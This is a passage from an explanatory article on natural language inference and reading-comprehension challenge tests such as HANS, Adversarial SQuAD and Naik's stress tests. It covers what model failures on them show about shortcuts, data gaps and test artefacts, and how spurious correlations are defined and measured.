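| Ordinals (fifth, 16th) | 663 | 2.1 | 21.0 | 5.4 | 40.7 | 56.6 |
| Planets (Mars, Venus) | 60 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 21.7 | 100.0 | 5.0 |

Photo captions often mention colours and rarely mention planets, which fits the scores in those rows. Ordinals and countries make up only 16% of the test but about 30% of Decomposable Attention's errors.

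KIM got only 5% of the planet examples right, though this category is small. KIM has access to WordNet, which contains every relation needed, as the lookup's perfect score shows. Supplying a model with a fact therefore does not ensure that the fact affects its answer.

Glockner and colleagues examined two possible causes of the errors. The first was the word vectors, which are similar for words such as "India" and "Malaysia" that occur in much the same contexts. Decomposable Attention keeps its pre-trained vectors fixed and compares aligned words, so two countries with nearly identical vectors look to it almost like one word repeated. If this causes errors, accuracy on contradictions should fall as the vectors get closer. The researchers measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and found this pattern:

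| Similarity of the two words | Decomposable Attention's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 46.2 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 42.3 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 37.5 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 29.7 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 20.2 |

Close vectors can't be the whole explanation, because ESIM and the Residual-Stacked-Encoder both start from the same kind of vectors and adjust them during training, yet ESIM got 25% of the country pairs right and the Residual-Stacked-Encoder got 66%. The study doesn't explain that difference.

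The second possible cause was a lack of examples. If many training contradictions have "man" in the premise and "woman" in the hypothesis, training can adjust the vectors until that pair of words signals contradiction. Glockner and colleagues therefore counted how often each pair of test words had occurred this way in SNLI's contradictions:

| Times the pair occurred in training contradictions | 0 | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100 or more |
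|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM's accuracy (%) | 40.2 | 70.6 | 91.4 | 92.1 | 97.5 | 98.5 |

This is only a correlation, and common pairs such as colours may also be easier for other reasons. But the rise is steep and comes mostly within the first ten examples, which suggests that ESIM learned many of these relations pair by pair.

Glockner and colleagues call this a very inefficient way to learn. A list of 200 countries contains 19,900 pairs. A person who knows that Mexico and Peru are separate countries doesn't need to see them contrasted in a caption even once, let alone five times.

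### Missing knowledge or a shortcut?

Researchers often cite the study as evidence that models exploit artefacts. For instance, *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) lists it among works that observed that models may get their scores by over-exploiting artefacts. *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018) cites it for the broader and safer claim that NLI models generalise poorly beyond the dataset they were trained on.

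A simpler explanation for much of the drop is that the models had not learned what the words meant. The best evidence comes from comparing ESIM with KIM, which is ESIM with WordNet added. Both models trained on the same SNLI pairs with the same artefacts, so if artefacts alone had caused ESIM's failure, KIM should have failed too. But KIM's accuracy dropped by only 5.1 points, compared with 22.3 for ESIM. ESIM's high accuracy on word pairs that were common in training also supports this explanation.

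The synonym results, however, do suggest that the models used a shortcut. Every hypothesis in the test repeats all but a word or so of its premise, so a model that relies on word overlap to detect entailment will answer "entailment" almost everywhere. That answer is correct for synonyms and wrong for contradictions. ESIM got 99.7% of the synonym pairs right, far more than the WordNet lookup. It seems unlikely that ESIM had learned synonyms better than WordNet records them but had not learned that Mexico and Peru are different countries. Glockner and colleagues concluded that the neural models probably did well on synonyms because of the overlap. KIM's results also fit this explanation. It beat ESIM in all of the 14 categories except synonyms, as one would expect of a model that answers "entailment" less readily.

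Li and colleagues published figures that show which wrong answers the models gave. They retrained ESIM on SNLI and found that it recognised 99.4% of the test's entailments, but only 22.6% of its "entailment" answers were correct. It must therefore have answered "entailment" about 4,300 times on a test with 982 entailments. It labelled about 86% of the roughly 3,800 contradictions it missed as entailment and the rest as neutral.

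A model that hasn't learned how two words are related can also err in a different direction. Li and colleagues also tested OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, which missed about 2,000 contradictions and labelled most of them neutral.

They also tested whether the models were sensitive to the direction of an entailment. Champagne is wine, but wine need not be champagne, so swapping the premise and hypothesis should change the label. Only 32 of the 982 entailments are one-way like this, and the rest are paraphrases that hold both ways. After the 32 pairs were swapped, BERT gave a net 31 fewer "entailment" answers, and ESIM gave only 8 fewer. ESIM was thus mostly responding to how similar the sentences were, not to which word was more general. The sample is very small, but the difference between the models is large.

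The two explanations are compatible. ESIM had not learned the relations between many of the words, so it couldn't tell a synonym from a rival term and usually answered "entailment". This tendency could have two causes, which the test doesn't separate. One is an artefact, since SNLI's workers often wrote entailments by deleting words from the caption, which makes word overlap a useful cue. The other is that similar word vectors make the two sentences nearly identical as inputs to the model, and a sentence entails itself. The second cause would remain even in a dataset without artefacts.

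### A test made mostly of contradictions

Of the 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and 47 are neutral. The imbalance probably comes from the method, since a colour or a country has many incompatible alternatives but few synonyms. A program that always answers "contradiction" would therefore score 87.4%, higher than every system in the original study, including the WordNet lookup.

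The models' failures are still real. The models trained on SNLI, where the three labels are about equally common, so they couldn't have learned from it that "contradiction" would be a good guess here. ESIM labelled thousands of contradictions as entailments. But the imbalance makes the overall score a poor measure of word knowledge, because a model would score higher if it answered "contradiction" more often for any reason. Glockner and colleagues warn about this in a footnote. They say the set is unsuitable for training or as a main test of NLI, and recommend using it only alongside SNLI's own test set.

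A fairer summary averages a model's accuracy on entailments and its accuracy on contradictions, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The first two columns below come from Li and colleagues, who trained every model on SNLI. The other two are calculated from their figures. All values are percentages.

| System | Entailments right | Contradictions right | Average of the two | Overall accuracy |
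|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "contradiction" | 0 | 100 | 50 | 87 |
| ESIM | 99.4 | 46.6 | 73 | 53 |
| GPT (2018) | 84.9 | 72.6 | 79 | 74 |
| KIM | 97.3 | 79.0 | 88 | 81 |
| BERT | 98.0 | 93.0 | 96 | 93 |

KIM has lower overall accuracy than a program that ignores its input, but a much higher average. The average leaves out the neutral pairs, but we can't learn much about any model from 47 pairs.

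ESIM's overall accuracy here is 53%, compared with 65.6% in the original study. Both teams trained the same design on the same dataset, so a single score on this test may depend a good deal on training details.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. Li and colleagues found a premise about a woman at a market, surrounded by onions, eggs, tomatoes, beans "and many other things". The test labels the pair neutral when "carrots" replaces "tomatoes" but contradiction when "pumpkins" does. Nothing in the sentences justifies the difference. Neutral seems the better label for both, since the woman has many other things for sale.

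### Scores since 2018

Pre-trained models soon did much better on the test. Chien and Kalita (2019), in *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, fine-tuned two sizes of BERT on MultiNLI, and the two models scored 92.2% and 94.2%. The larger size of MT-DNN, a version of BERT with extra training on nine language tasks, scored 94.8%. Chien and Kalita compare these results with ESIM's 65.6% after training on SNLI. ESIM's 74.9% after training on both SNLI and MultiNLI is a closer comparison, but the gap is still wide.

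They attribute the improvement mainly to pre-training on a large, varied collection of text. That is plausible, because Li and colleagues' BERT did equally well when fine-tuned only on SNLI, so MultiNLI cannot be the main reason. Pre-training also covers relations that WordNet lacks. Li and colleagues found that BERT, but not KIM, correctly handled a pair that changes a neighbourhood from "sun-lit" to "moon-lit", words that WordNet doesn't link.

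BERT still made mistakes where a single word had to be matched to the right part of a sentence. One premise describes two people inside a café and two men outside it, and the hypothesis places the two people outside. KIM recognised the contradiction, but BERT did not. Every word of the hypothesis, including "outside", already occurs in the premise, which is when overlap misleads most. This is only one example, but it suggests that a high score on single-word changes doesn't rule out reliance on overlap. Chien and Kalita's BERT models also failed on many of the examples that McCoy and colleagues had built to expose word matching.

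Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* that the test was no longer difficult for fine-tuned models, although several other challenge sets still were. They fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters. Models of various designs and sizes did well on the test, and the best scored 97.9%, which was above the human estimate and 6.7 points above the same model's accuracy on its ordinary test set.

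Two of their results were much lower. Mistral-7B scored 77.8% with eight worked examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning. An 11-billion-parameter T5 model scored 78.3% after fine-tuning on WANLI, an NLI dataset that crowd workers and a language model produced together. Both scores are below the 87.4% for always answering "contradiction".

These models may still have learned that Mexico and Peru are different countries. Without SNLI's same-event assumption, "neutral" is a reasonable answer to a pair about a man in Mexico and a man in Peru, but this test would count it as an error. T5 scored 92% on McCoy and colleagues' examples, which makes a general reliance on overlap less likely. A breakdown of the wrong answers, like the one Li and colleagues' figures allow for ESIM, would help settle the question.

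There appear to be no published scores on this test for models released in 2025 or 2026. Researchers have had little reason to run it since fine-tuned models passed the human estimate. A near-perfect score from a new model would be hard to interpret, because the pairs and their labels have been online since 2018 and may well be in its training data.

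## What have other breaking tests found, and what does a failure prove?

Glockner and colleagues changed one word at a time. Other researchers rearranged the words of a premise or added text that shouldn't affect the answer. Models from 2017 to 2019 did badly on most of these tests too. The low scores show that the models were fragile, but not why. Follow-up experiments point to different causes for different tests.

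### HANS and its three rules

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to check whether models follow any of three simple rules:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. By this rule, "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced".
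- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. By this rule, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept".

The constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule, which is a special case of the lexical overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues made sure that the examples for one rule did not also fall under a narrower one, so that they could measure each rule separately.

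HANS has 10,000 sentence pairs for each rule, with 1,000 generated from each of ten templates. The rule gives the right answer in half of the templates and the wrong answer in the rest. Every noun in the core vocabulary can sensibly go with every verb, so a model can't pass by spotting absurd sentences such as "The book read the student". If a template depends on how a particular verb behaves, that verb appears at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in each grammatical pattern the template needs. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences.

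McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI: Decomposable Attention, ESIM, BERT and SPINN, which combines words according to the sentence's grammatical structure. The models were nearly always right on pairs where the rules give the right answer. The table shows their percentage accuracy on the other half of HANS, where the rules give the wrong answer, averaged over the five templates for each rule. Random guessing would score 50%.

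| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| ESIM | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| BERT | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT's accuracy varied widely between templates, which the averages don't show. It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Its best result on lexical overlap was 39%, for conjunctions such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" followed by "The presidents saw the tourists". Even 39% overstates its ability, because on conjunctions where the hypothesis does follow, BERT got only 77% right, compared with at least 98% on every other kind of entailed pair. It seems to have answered "entailment" less often for these sentences in general, and to have been only slightly able to tell the valid ones from the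 invalid ones.

A single overall score on HANS is easy to misread for a similar reason. Half of the pairs are entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. *UNMASK* reports 52.4% for a BERT model with standard training, which looks like guessing, but the same model got only 9.5% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right.

People also find HANS harder than MultiNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in another study, though three linguists got 97% on HANS. Some of its sentences are of a kind known to mislead readers. In an older psychology experiment, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said afterwards that Jerry had played the violin. However, the crowd workers were about as accurate on entailed pairs (75%) as on non-entailed ones (77%), while nearly all of the models' errors were of one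 kind. That imbalance is better evidence of a shortcut than the low scores are, because a test that was merely difficult would produce errors of both kinds.

### Stress tests with irrelevant phrases

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) read 100 MultiNLI examples that a leading model had got wrong and sorted them by likely cause. The largest group, 29%, involved misleading word overlap, and 13% involved negation words. They then wrote programs to generate large test sets for six of these weaknesses.

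Three of the tests add a phrase that is always true. Logically, this doesn't change whether the original sentence is true, so the correct label stays the same. For the word overlap test, Naik and colleagues added "and true is true" to every hypothesis in MultiNLI's development set. For the negation test, they added "and false is not true" instead. For the length test, they added "and true is true" five times to the premise.

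The other three tests change the content or spelling. The antonym test replaces a word with its opposite, turning "I love the Cinderella story" into "I hate the Cinderella story". The number test changes quantities in sentences from algebra problems, and the spelling test adds a typo to the hypothesis.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the six models tested. All of them turn each sentence into a list of numbers before comparing the two. Random guessing would score about 33% on every test. Every pair in the antonym test is a contradiction.

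| Test | Stacked encoder | Gated-attention encoder | Simple two-way reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, unchanged | 74.2 | 73.7 | 70.2 |
| Word overlap | 47.2 | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| Negation | 39.5 | 52.4 | 51.4 |
| Length | 48.2 | 63.7 | 49.7 |
| Spelling | 51.1 | 68.3 | 65.0 |
| Numbers | 21.2 | 30.3 | 31.3 |
| Antonyms | 15.1 | 11.6 | 13.2 |

The added phrases are strange, but they don't seem to confuse people much. When Naik and colleagues asked annotators to label samples from two of the tests, the annotators agreed with the intended label for 91% of the word overlap pairs and 85% of the length pairs, which is close to the usual agreement on MultiNLI.

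The negation test was built to catch models treating "not" as a sign of contradiction, since negation words are common in MultiNLI's contradictions. Accuracy fell by about 23 points on average across the six models, but the test seems to have mostly caught a different shortcut, reliance on word overlap. This only became clear when Naik and colleagues counted each type of error. Relying on "not" would have increased wrong "contradiction" answers, but only wrong "neutral" answers increased. The likely reason is that "false", "is" and "true" don't occur in most premises, so adding them lowers the word overlap between the two sentences.

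### A distracting sentence in a reading test

Researchers have also built breaking tests for other tasks, such as question answering. SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, contains 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, and each answer is a stretch of text in the paragraph. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one sentence to the end of each paragraph. The new sentence resembles the question but doesn't answer it.

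Their program made these sentences in four steps, which one of their examples illustrates:

1. It changed key words in the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. It chose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combined the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
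4. Crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that conflicted with the true answer.

This could produce several versions of a sentence for one question. In the main test, Jia and Liang tried each version on the model and kept the one that led to the worst answer. They scored answers by F1, which here gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. Across 16 published models, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

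People's F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of this drop comes from keeping only the worst result across up to five versions of each question. Anyone who answers that many versions will sometimes slip. Jia and Liang therefore ran a second test with one randomly chosen sentence per question. On that test, people scored 89.2, still far above the 16 models' average of about 47.

For the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the new wrong answers came from the added sentence. The models were more likely to still answer correctly when the question repeated a phrase from the original paragraph word for word. They also did better on short questions, where changing one word leaves little resemblance between the question and the added sentence. Both patterns suggest that the models were picking answers from the sentence most similar to the question.

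*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) supports this with a later model. It estimates how much each word of the question contributed to the model's answer in 100 of these examples. Some added sentences misled the model by changing an important word to which it had given little or no weight, so it in effect did not distinguish the question from the decoy.

Jia and Liang contrast this with the better-known failures of image classifiers, which are so sensitive to irrelevant changes that invisible noise can change their answer. The reading models were not sensitive enough to changes that mattered.

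### An argument test with its cues removed

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, were suspicious of BERT's success on an argument comprehension task. The model sees a claim, such as "Google is not a harmful monopoly", and a reason, such as "People can choose not to use Google", and must choose which of two assumptions makes the reason support the claim. In this example, the choices are that other search engines don't redirect to Google, or that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, only three points below untrained people, after training on just 1,210 examples.

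BERT still reached 71% accuracy when given only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason. One cue was the word "not", which appeared in only one of the two assumptions in 64% of the items. In those items, the assumption with "not" was correct 61% of the time. In the test set alone, that figure was only 52%, so BERT must also have used other cues.

Niven and Kao then balanced the data by adding a copy of each item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. Each word in the assumptions then appeared in the right answer exactly as often as in the wrong one. BERT's best score fell to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

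They conclude that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". The balanced test supports this for BERT trained on this small dataset. Their other argument is weaker because it adds up gains between the best runs with different parts of the input, and the median runs don't add up in the same way. Median accuracy was 67.5% with the assumptions alone and dropped to 57.4% when BERT also saw the reason.

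In *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (The Gradient, 2019), Benjamin Heinzerling objects to calling this balanced dataset "adversarial", because the dataset doesn't mislead the model. Balancing makes a cue useless, so a model that relies on it scores about 50%. HANS includes examples where the cue points to the wrong answer, so a model that relies on it scores about 0% on them. A score near zero is therefore evidence that the model follows the suspected rule, while a score near chance shows only that the model can't do the task once the cue stops helping.

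### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A model may do badly on a breaking test because it is unable to learn what the test requires, or because its training data lacked examples of that kind. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell which is the cause. They take a model trained on an ordinary dataset, fine-tune it on a small number of examples from the breaking test, and measure its accuracy again on unseen examples from both the dataset and the test. The name comes from vaccination, where a small dose of a pathogen prepares the body for the disease.

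They describe three outcomes:

- **The model now does well on both tests.** The original training data probably lacked variety, and the model could learn the missing part easily.
- **Neither score changes much.** The breaking test has probably found a weakness in the model itself.
- **The score on the original test falls.** The two datasets conflict in some way, for instance because one contains artefacts that the other doesn't.

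Liu and colleagues tried this with ESIM and Decomposable Attention on five of the stress tests, and with two reading models on Adversarial SQuAD, the version of Jia and Liang's test with one random sentence. They used at most 1,000 examples from each test.

| Breaking test | Effect on the gap between the two tests | Effect on the original score |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, negation | ESIM closed over 90% of it with 100 examples | Stayed high |
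| Spelling, length | Little change | Stayed high |
| Numbers | ESIM closed all of it with 100 examples, Decomposable Attention with 750 | Fell substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | BiDAF, a reading model, closed over 60% of it with 400 examples | Fell |

A hundred examples are less than 0.03% of MultiNLI's training set. If so few can fix a model's results on word overlap and negation, the model probably failed those tests because of a gap in its training data.

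The number test is the most instructive case, because ESIM can hardly have learned arithmetic from 100 sentence pairs. Liu and colleagues looked for an easier explanation and found one in how the test was built. To make an entailed pair, the program might turn "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" into "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement". To make a neutral pair, it swapped the two sentences of an entailed pair. To make a contradiction, it changed a number, or put "more than" or "less than" in front of an unchanged one. The position of these phrases therefore gives away most of the labels:

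1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction".
2. If the premise contains one of them, answer "neutral".
3. If only the hypothesis contains one, answer "entailment".

These rules label 6,233 of the 7,596 pairs correctly, or 82%, without comparing any numbers. (Liu and colleagues state the last two rules with premise and hypothesis swapped, which doesn't match Naik and colleagues' description of how they made the pairs, but the count is the same either way.) The breaking test had its own artefact, and fine-tuning taught the models to use it. These rules are useless outside the test, which would explain why accuracy on MultiNLI fell.

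The method has limits, some of which Liu and colleagues point out. It is not very informative when one label dominates a test, as in the antonym test, because a model can learn to give that label every time. Unchanged scores are also weak evidence of a weakness in the model. On the length test, ESIM scored only 2.5 points below its ordinary score, so there was little to repair. On the spelling test, a version of ESIM that could read individual letters improved no more than the standard one. This suggests that the problem isn't simply an inability to read letters, but a thousand examples may be too few to learn about misspellings.

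### Repairs that fit only the test

A model can also pass a breaking test after extra training by learning something specific to that test. Naik and colleagues saw this when they added "and false is not true" to a copy of every training example. The simple two-way reader in the table above improved from 51.4% to 68.9% on the negation test, almost its normal accuracy. When they replaced the phrase in the test with "green is not red", accuracy dropped to 49.0%. The model had learned to ignore one phrase, and there is no sign that it had learned to ignore irrelevant statements in general. ESIM's quick recovery on the same test may have had the same cause.

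Jia and Liang found much the same thing with BiDAF. Training it on paragraphs with distracting sentences raised its F1 on their main test from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the distracting sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". F1 fell to 39.2, compared with 34.3 for a model without the extra training. BiDAF had apparently learned to skip the last sentence and to avoid certain names.

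Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, measured how much of the gain from adversarial fine-tuning depends on the position of the distracting sentence. They fine-tuned a small ELECTRA model on 700 examples from Adversarial SQuAD, then tested it on paragraphs in their original order and on copies with the sentences shuffled. F1 rose by 10.3 points on the original paragraphs but by only 4.9 on the shuffled ones, so about half of the gain seems to depend on the distracting sentence being in its usual place.

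Chen and Tanrikulu got better results by choosing the 500 training examples on which the model's answers had varied most from one round of training to the next. F1 rose by 12.4 points on the usual paragraphs and 7.0 on the shuffled ones. They suggest that the benefit doesn't depend on the position of the distracting sentence, but the gain was more than 40% smaller after shuffling, so it must depend on position to some degree. They also don't mention keeping the fine-tuning examples out of the test, and any overlap could have raised both scores.

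### Training on examples like those in HANS

McCoy and colleagues added many more examples to MultiNLI's training set. These were 30,000 new pairs, about 8% of the set's size, generated from the same templates as HANS but without repeating any of its sentences. ESIM, SPINN and BERT then did very well on HANS. Decomposable Attention still failed on templates where the answer depends on word order, which it ignores. It treats "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor" as the same input. This is a clear case of a weakness in the model, and it shows that low scores on HANS had different causes in different models.

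The extra training had little effect on ordinary accuracy for BERT (84.1% to 84.4% on MultiNLI) and ESIM, but Decomposable Attention fell from 72.4% to 66.0% and SPINN from 67.0% to 63.9%.

McCoy and colleagues checked whether the models had merely memorised the templates by repeating the training without six of the 30 templates, then testing the models on those six. They did this five times, leaving out different templates each time. BERT did well on unseen templates that begin with an adverb, where it had to distinguish "Certainly the lawyers resigned" from "Probably the lawyers resigned". But it scored 0% on entailed passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" followed by "The tourists supported the authors". The training data still contained passives that were not entailments, so BERT had probably learned to answer "non-entailment" to every passive.

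Some apparent successes look doubtful for the same reason. When two templates with subordinate clauses were left out, BERT scored 100% on "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and similar sentences, where it doesn't follow that the senators ran. It scored 3% on sentences such as "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors", where it does follow that the banker ran. BERT was answering "non-entailment" almost every time, so the 100% is not evidence that it had learned what "unless" means.

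The best evidence that the extra training helped BERT more broadly comes from a separate dataset of comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. Its sentences use different words and a kind of construction that HANS doesn't contain. BERT improved greatly on the short examples and modestly on the long ones.

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, ran the opposite experiment. They gave Llama 2 additional training on artificial pairs in which every entailment followed the lexical overlap rule and no other pair did. Its accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs fell towards zero. Together with McCoy and colleagues' results, this shows that training data can both create and largely remove the failure. Ordinary machine-written training data didn't consistently have a similar effect, though Zhang and Pavlick had expected it to because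 such data might exaggerate existing patterns.

### Four explanations for a failure

A failure on a breaking test may come from a shortcut, a gap in the training data, a weakness in the model, or an artefact in the test itself. These causes can overlap. For example, a model often keeps relying on a shortcut because its training data lack examples that contradict it.

A model that uses a shortcut should give the particular wrong answer that the shortcut predicts, and do well where the shortcut is right. The models' results on HANS fit both predictions. The negation test results fit neither well, since the models answered "neutral" rather than "contradiction". Even when results fit well, more than one rule may explain them. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) describes models that received only abstract meaning representations, which are diagrams of each sentence's meaning. They favoured "entailment"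 on HANS even more than models trained on text. These models can't have been matching runs of words, because their input had none. The study suggests that they may have matched the symbols in the diagrams instead.

If the problem is a gap in the data, adding a few varied examples should fix it, and the improvement should carry over to cases that differ from those examples. If the model is too weak, suitable training data shouldn't help. Decomposable Attention's trouble with word order is an example of the second case, but one trained model is poor evidence about a whole design. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, but their scores on HANS pairs with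 subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66%. BERT's 0% in the original study was therefore partly bad luck. But even the best of the 100 models was wrong about a third of the time on a distinction any English speaker can make.

Artefacts in the test include accidental patterns like those in the number test, wrong labels, and the way the builders chose the examples. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) discusses tests made only of examples that a certain model got wrong. That model scores zero on such a test by definition, however good it is, and similar models will also score badly. Since people disagree about some labels, someone could even build a test on which a careful person scores zero. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of ability. This objection applies in part to Jia and Liang's main test, which tries several added sentences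 and keeps the one that most harms the model's answer, but not to their test that adds a random sentence. It doesn't apply to HANS, whose builders generated every pair from templates without looking at any model's answers.

How researchers prompt a model can also lower its score. In *Lost in Inference*, Llama and Mistral models not trained to follow instructions did rather poorly on HANS and three other NLI datasets when the prompt contained only the question. Adding one worked example improved their accuracy considerably. One example can hardly teach a model grammar, so they must have failed earlier partly because the prompt hadn't shown what kind of answer to give.

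*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) measures a related effect by deleting the nouns from MultiNLI pairs. Without nouns, GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer to 65% of the pairs, up from 38%, and its accuracy fell by 28.2 points. Some of the apparent loss of ability was a shift towards a default answer, and correcting for this preference reduced the fall to 20.9 points. Measured by ordinary accuracy, another model kept only 22% of its advantage over guessing, but the corrected figure was 49%.

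A valid failure also applies only to the models tested. Bowman found that many articles cite Jia and Liang's results as if they described current systems. Of the models Jia and Liang tested in 2017, the one that did best on ordinary SQuAD questions had an F1 of 39 on their main test. BERT reached 64 in 2018 and XLNet, another pre-trained model, reached 69 in 2019, halving the error within two years.

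## When is a correlation spurious rather than useful?

Anyone who builds a breaking test has already decided that a model shouldn't use a certain cue. That decision is easy to accept for word matching on HANS, where the rule gives plainly wrong answers. Other cases are less clear. A film review with the word "amazing" is usually positive, and an SNLI pair with the word "nobody" is nearly always a contradiction. Many people would say that a model is cheating if it relies on "nobody" but using common sense if it relies on "amazing", though the difference is hard to explain.

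In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other, for example because both have a common cause. Machine-learning researchers rarely use the word so strictly. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12. More often, researchers objected that a correlation would not hold on new data (44% of papers), was irrelevant to the task (36%), was harmful (28%) or wouldn't be used by a person (18%).

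A cue can be open to some of these objections and not others. Bell and Wang discuss a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to rely on a metal token. Technicians place the token in the corner of the image, and its position varies slightly between hospitals. All four objections apply to that model. If a model instead used a real sign of disease that doctors had overlooked, the only objection would be that a person wouldn't use it, and few patients would consider that a problem.

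### No single word should predict the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They hold that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single simple feature, such as a word, and the label is spurious. Their reason is that meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" can occur in a negated sentence or a sarcastic one, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. They call a task a competency problem if each feature, taken alone, leaves all the labels equally likely:

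p(label | feature) = 1 / (number of labels)

They accept that "amazing" is a useful cue for someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately. Their definition is for researchers who want to know whether a machine understands how people express sentiment.

Gardner and colleagues also model how a dataset comes to violate this condition. Suppose that examples containing "amazing" are at first evenly split between positive and negative. A person collecting the data looks at each one, and whenever "amazing" occurs in a negative example, the person rejects it with probability *r* and draws another. Of every 100 examples with the word, all 50 positive ones stay, but only 50(1 − *r*) negative ones do. The share of positive examples among those that stay is therefore

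p(positive | "amazing") = 50 / (50 + 50(1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*)

This is 1/2 without bias, 2/3 if *r* is 0.5, and 1 if the person rejects every negative example. The size of the dataset doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce the bias. Adding more workers helps only if their habits differ enough to cancel out, which is unlikely for habits that come from shared instructions. The model describes the result of workers' habits, and Gardner and colleagues don't claim that workers really write sentences and throw them away.

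More data does make a bias easier to detect. If a word occurs *n* times, the observed share *p̂* varies around the true share *p* with variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. (The formula printed in *Competency Problems* squares *p*(1 − *p*), which makes the variance too small.) To test whether a word is linked to a label, Gardner and colleagues calculate

z = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

Here *p*₀ is the share expected without bias, which is 1/2 for two labels and 1/3 for SNLI. The result, *z*, is the number of standard errors between the observed and expected shares. Testing SNLI's roughly 28,000 distinct words at the usual thresholds would produce many false positives, so the researchers divide their 1% significance level by 28,000. A word then needs a *z* of about 4.96 to count as significant.

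With two labels and *r* = 0.5, the expected share is 2/3 and z is √*n*/3, which reaches the threshold at about 220 occurrences. With *r* = 0.1, the expected share is only 52.6%, and reaching the threshold takes about 8,900 occurrences. Because the observed share varies, the test would detect the bias about half the time at these counts and more reliably above them.

The test handles rare words without the artificial counts that Gururangan and colleagues had to add. In the invented dataset from the mutual information example, "asleep" gets a z of 17, while "zither", which occurs only once, gets 1.4. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) reports that "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other pairs in SNLI's training set, which gives a z of about 68.

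The test also flags many common words that lean only slightly towards one label, such as "to" and "for" towards neutral and "near" towards entailment, because a small bias in a frequent word can produce a large z. In a two-label dataset, it would flag a word that occurs 100,000 times if 50.8% of its examples had the same label. Gardner and colleagues write that datasets will increasingly deviate from competency problems as they grow, but in their model the expected deviation stays the same and only becomes easier to detect.

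To find out whether models rely on such words, they tested a version of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI. They gave it one word at a time, as either the premise or the hypothesis, and left the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. On average, the model gave entailment a probability 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral.

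Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a model may treat a word differently in a real sentence than on its own. A one-word input also has no correct label, so guessing from the word is hardly a mistake. Serrano and colleagues instead used real test pairs containing any of 137 words strongly linked to a label. They compared RoBERTa's accuracy on pairs with the word's usual label and pairs with a different one. Accuracy was higher on the usual labels in all three training runs, by a margin that would arise by chance less than once in 10²² tries. This may be partly because pairs with unusual labels are harder or more often mislabelled.

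### Would changing the word change the label?

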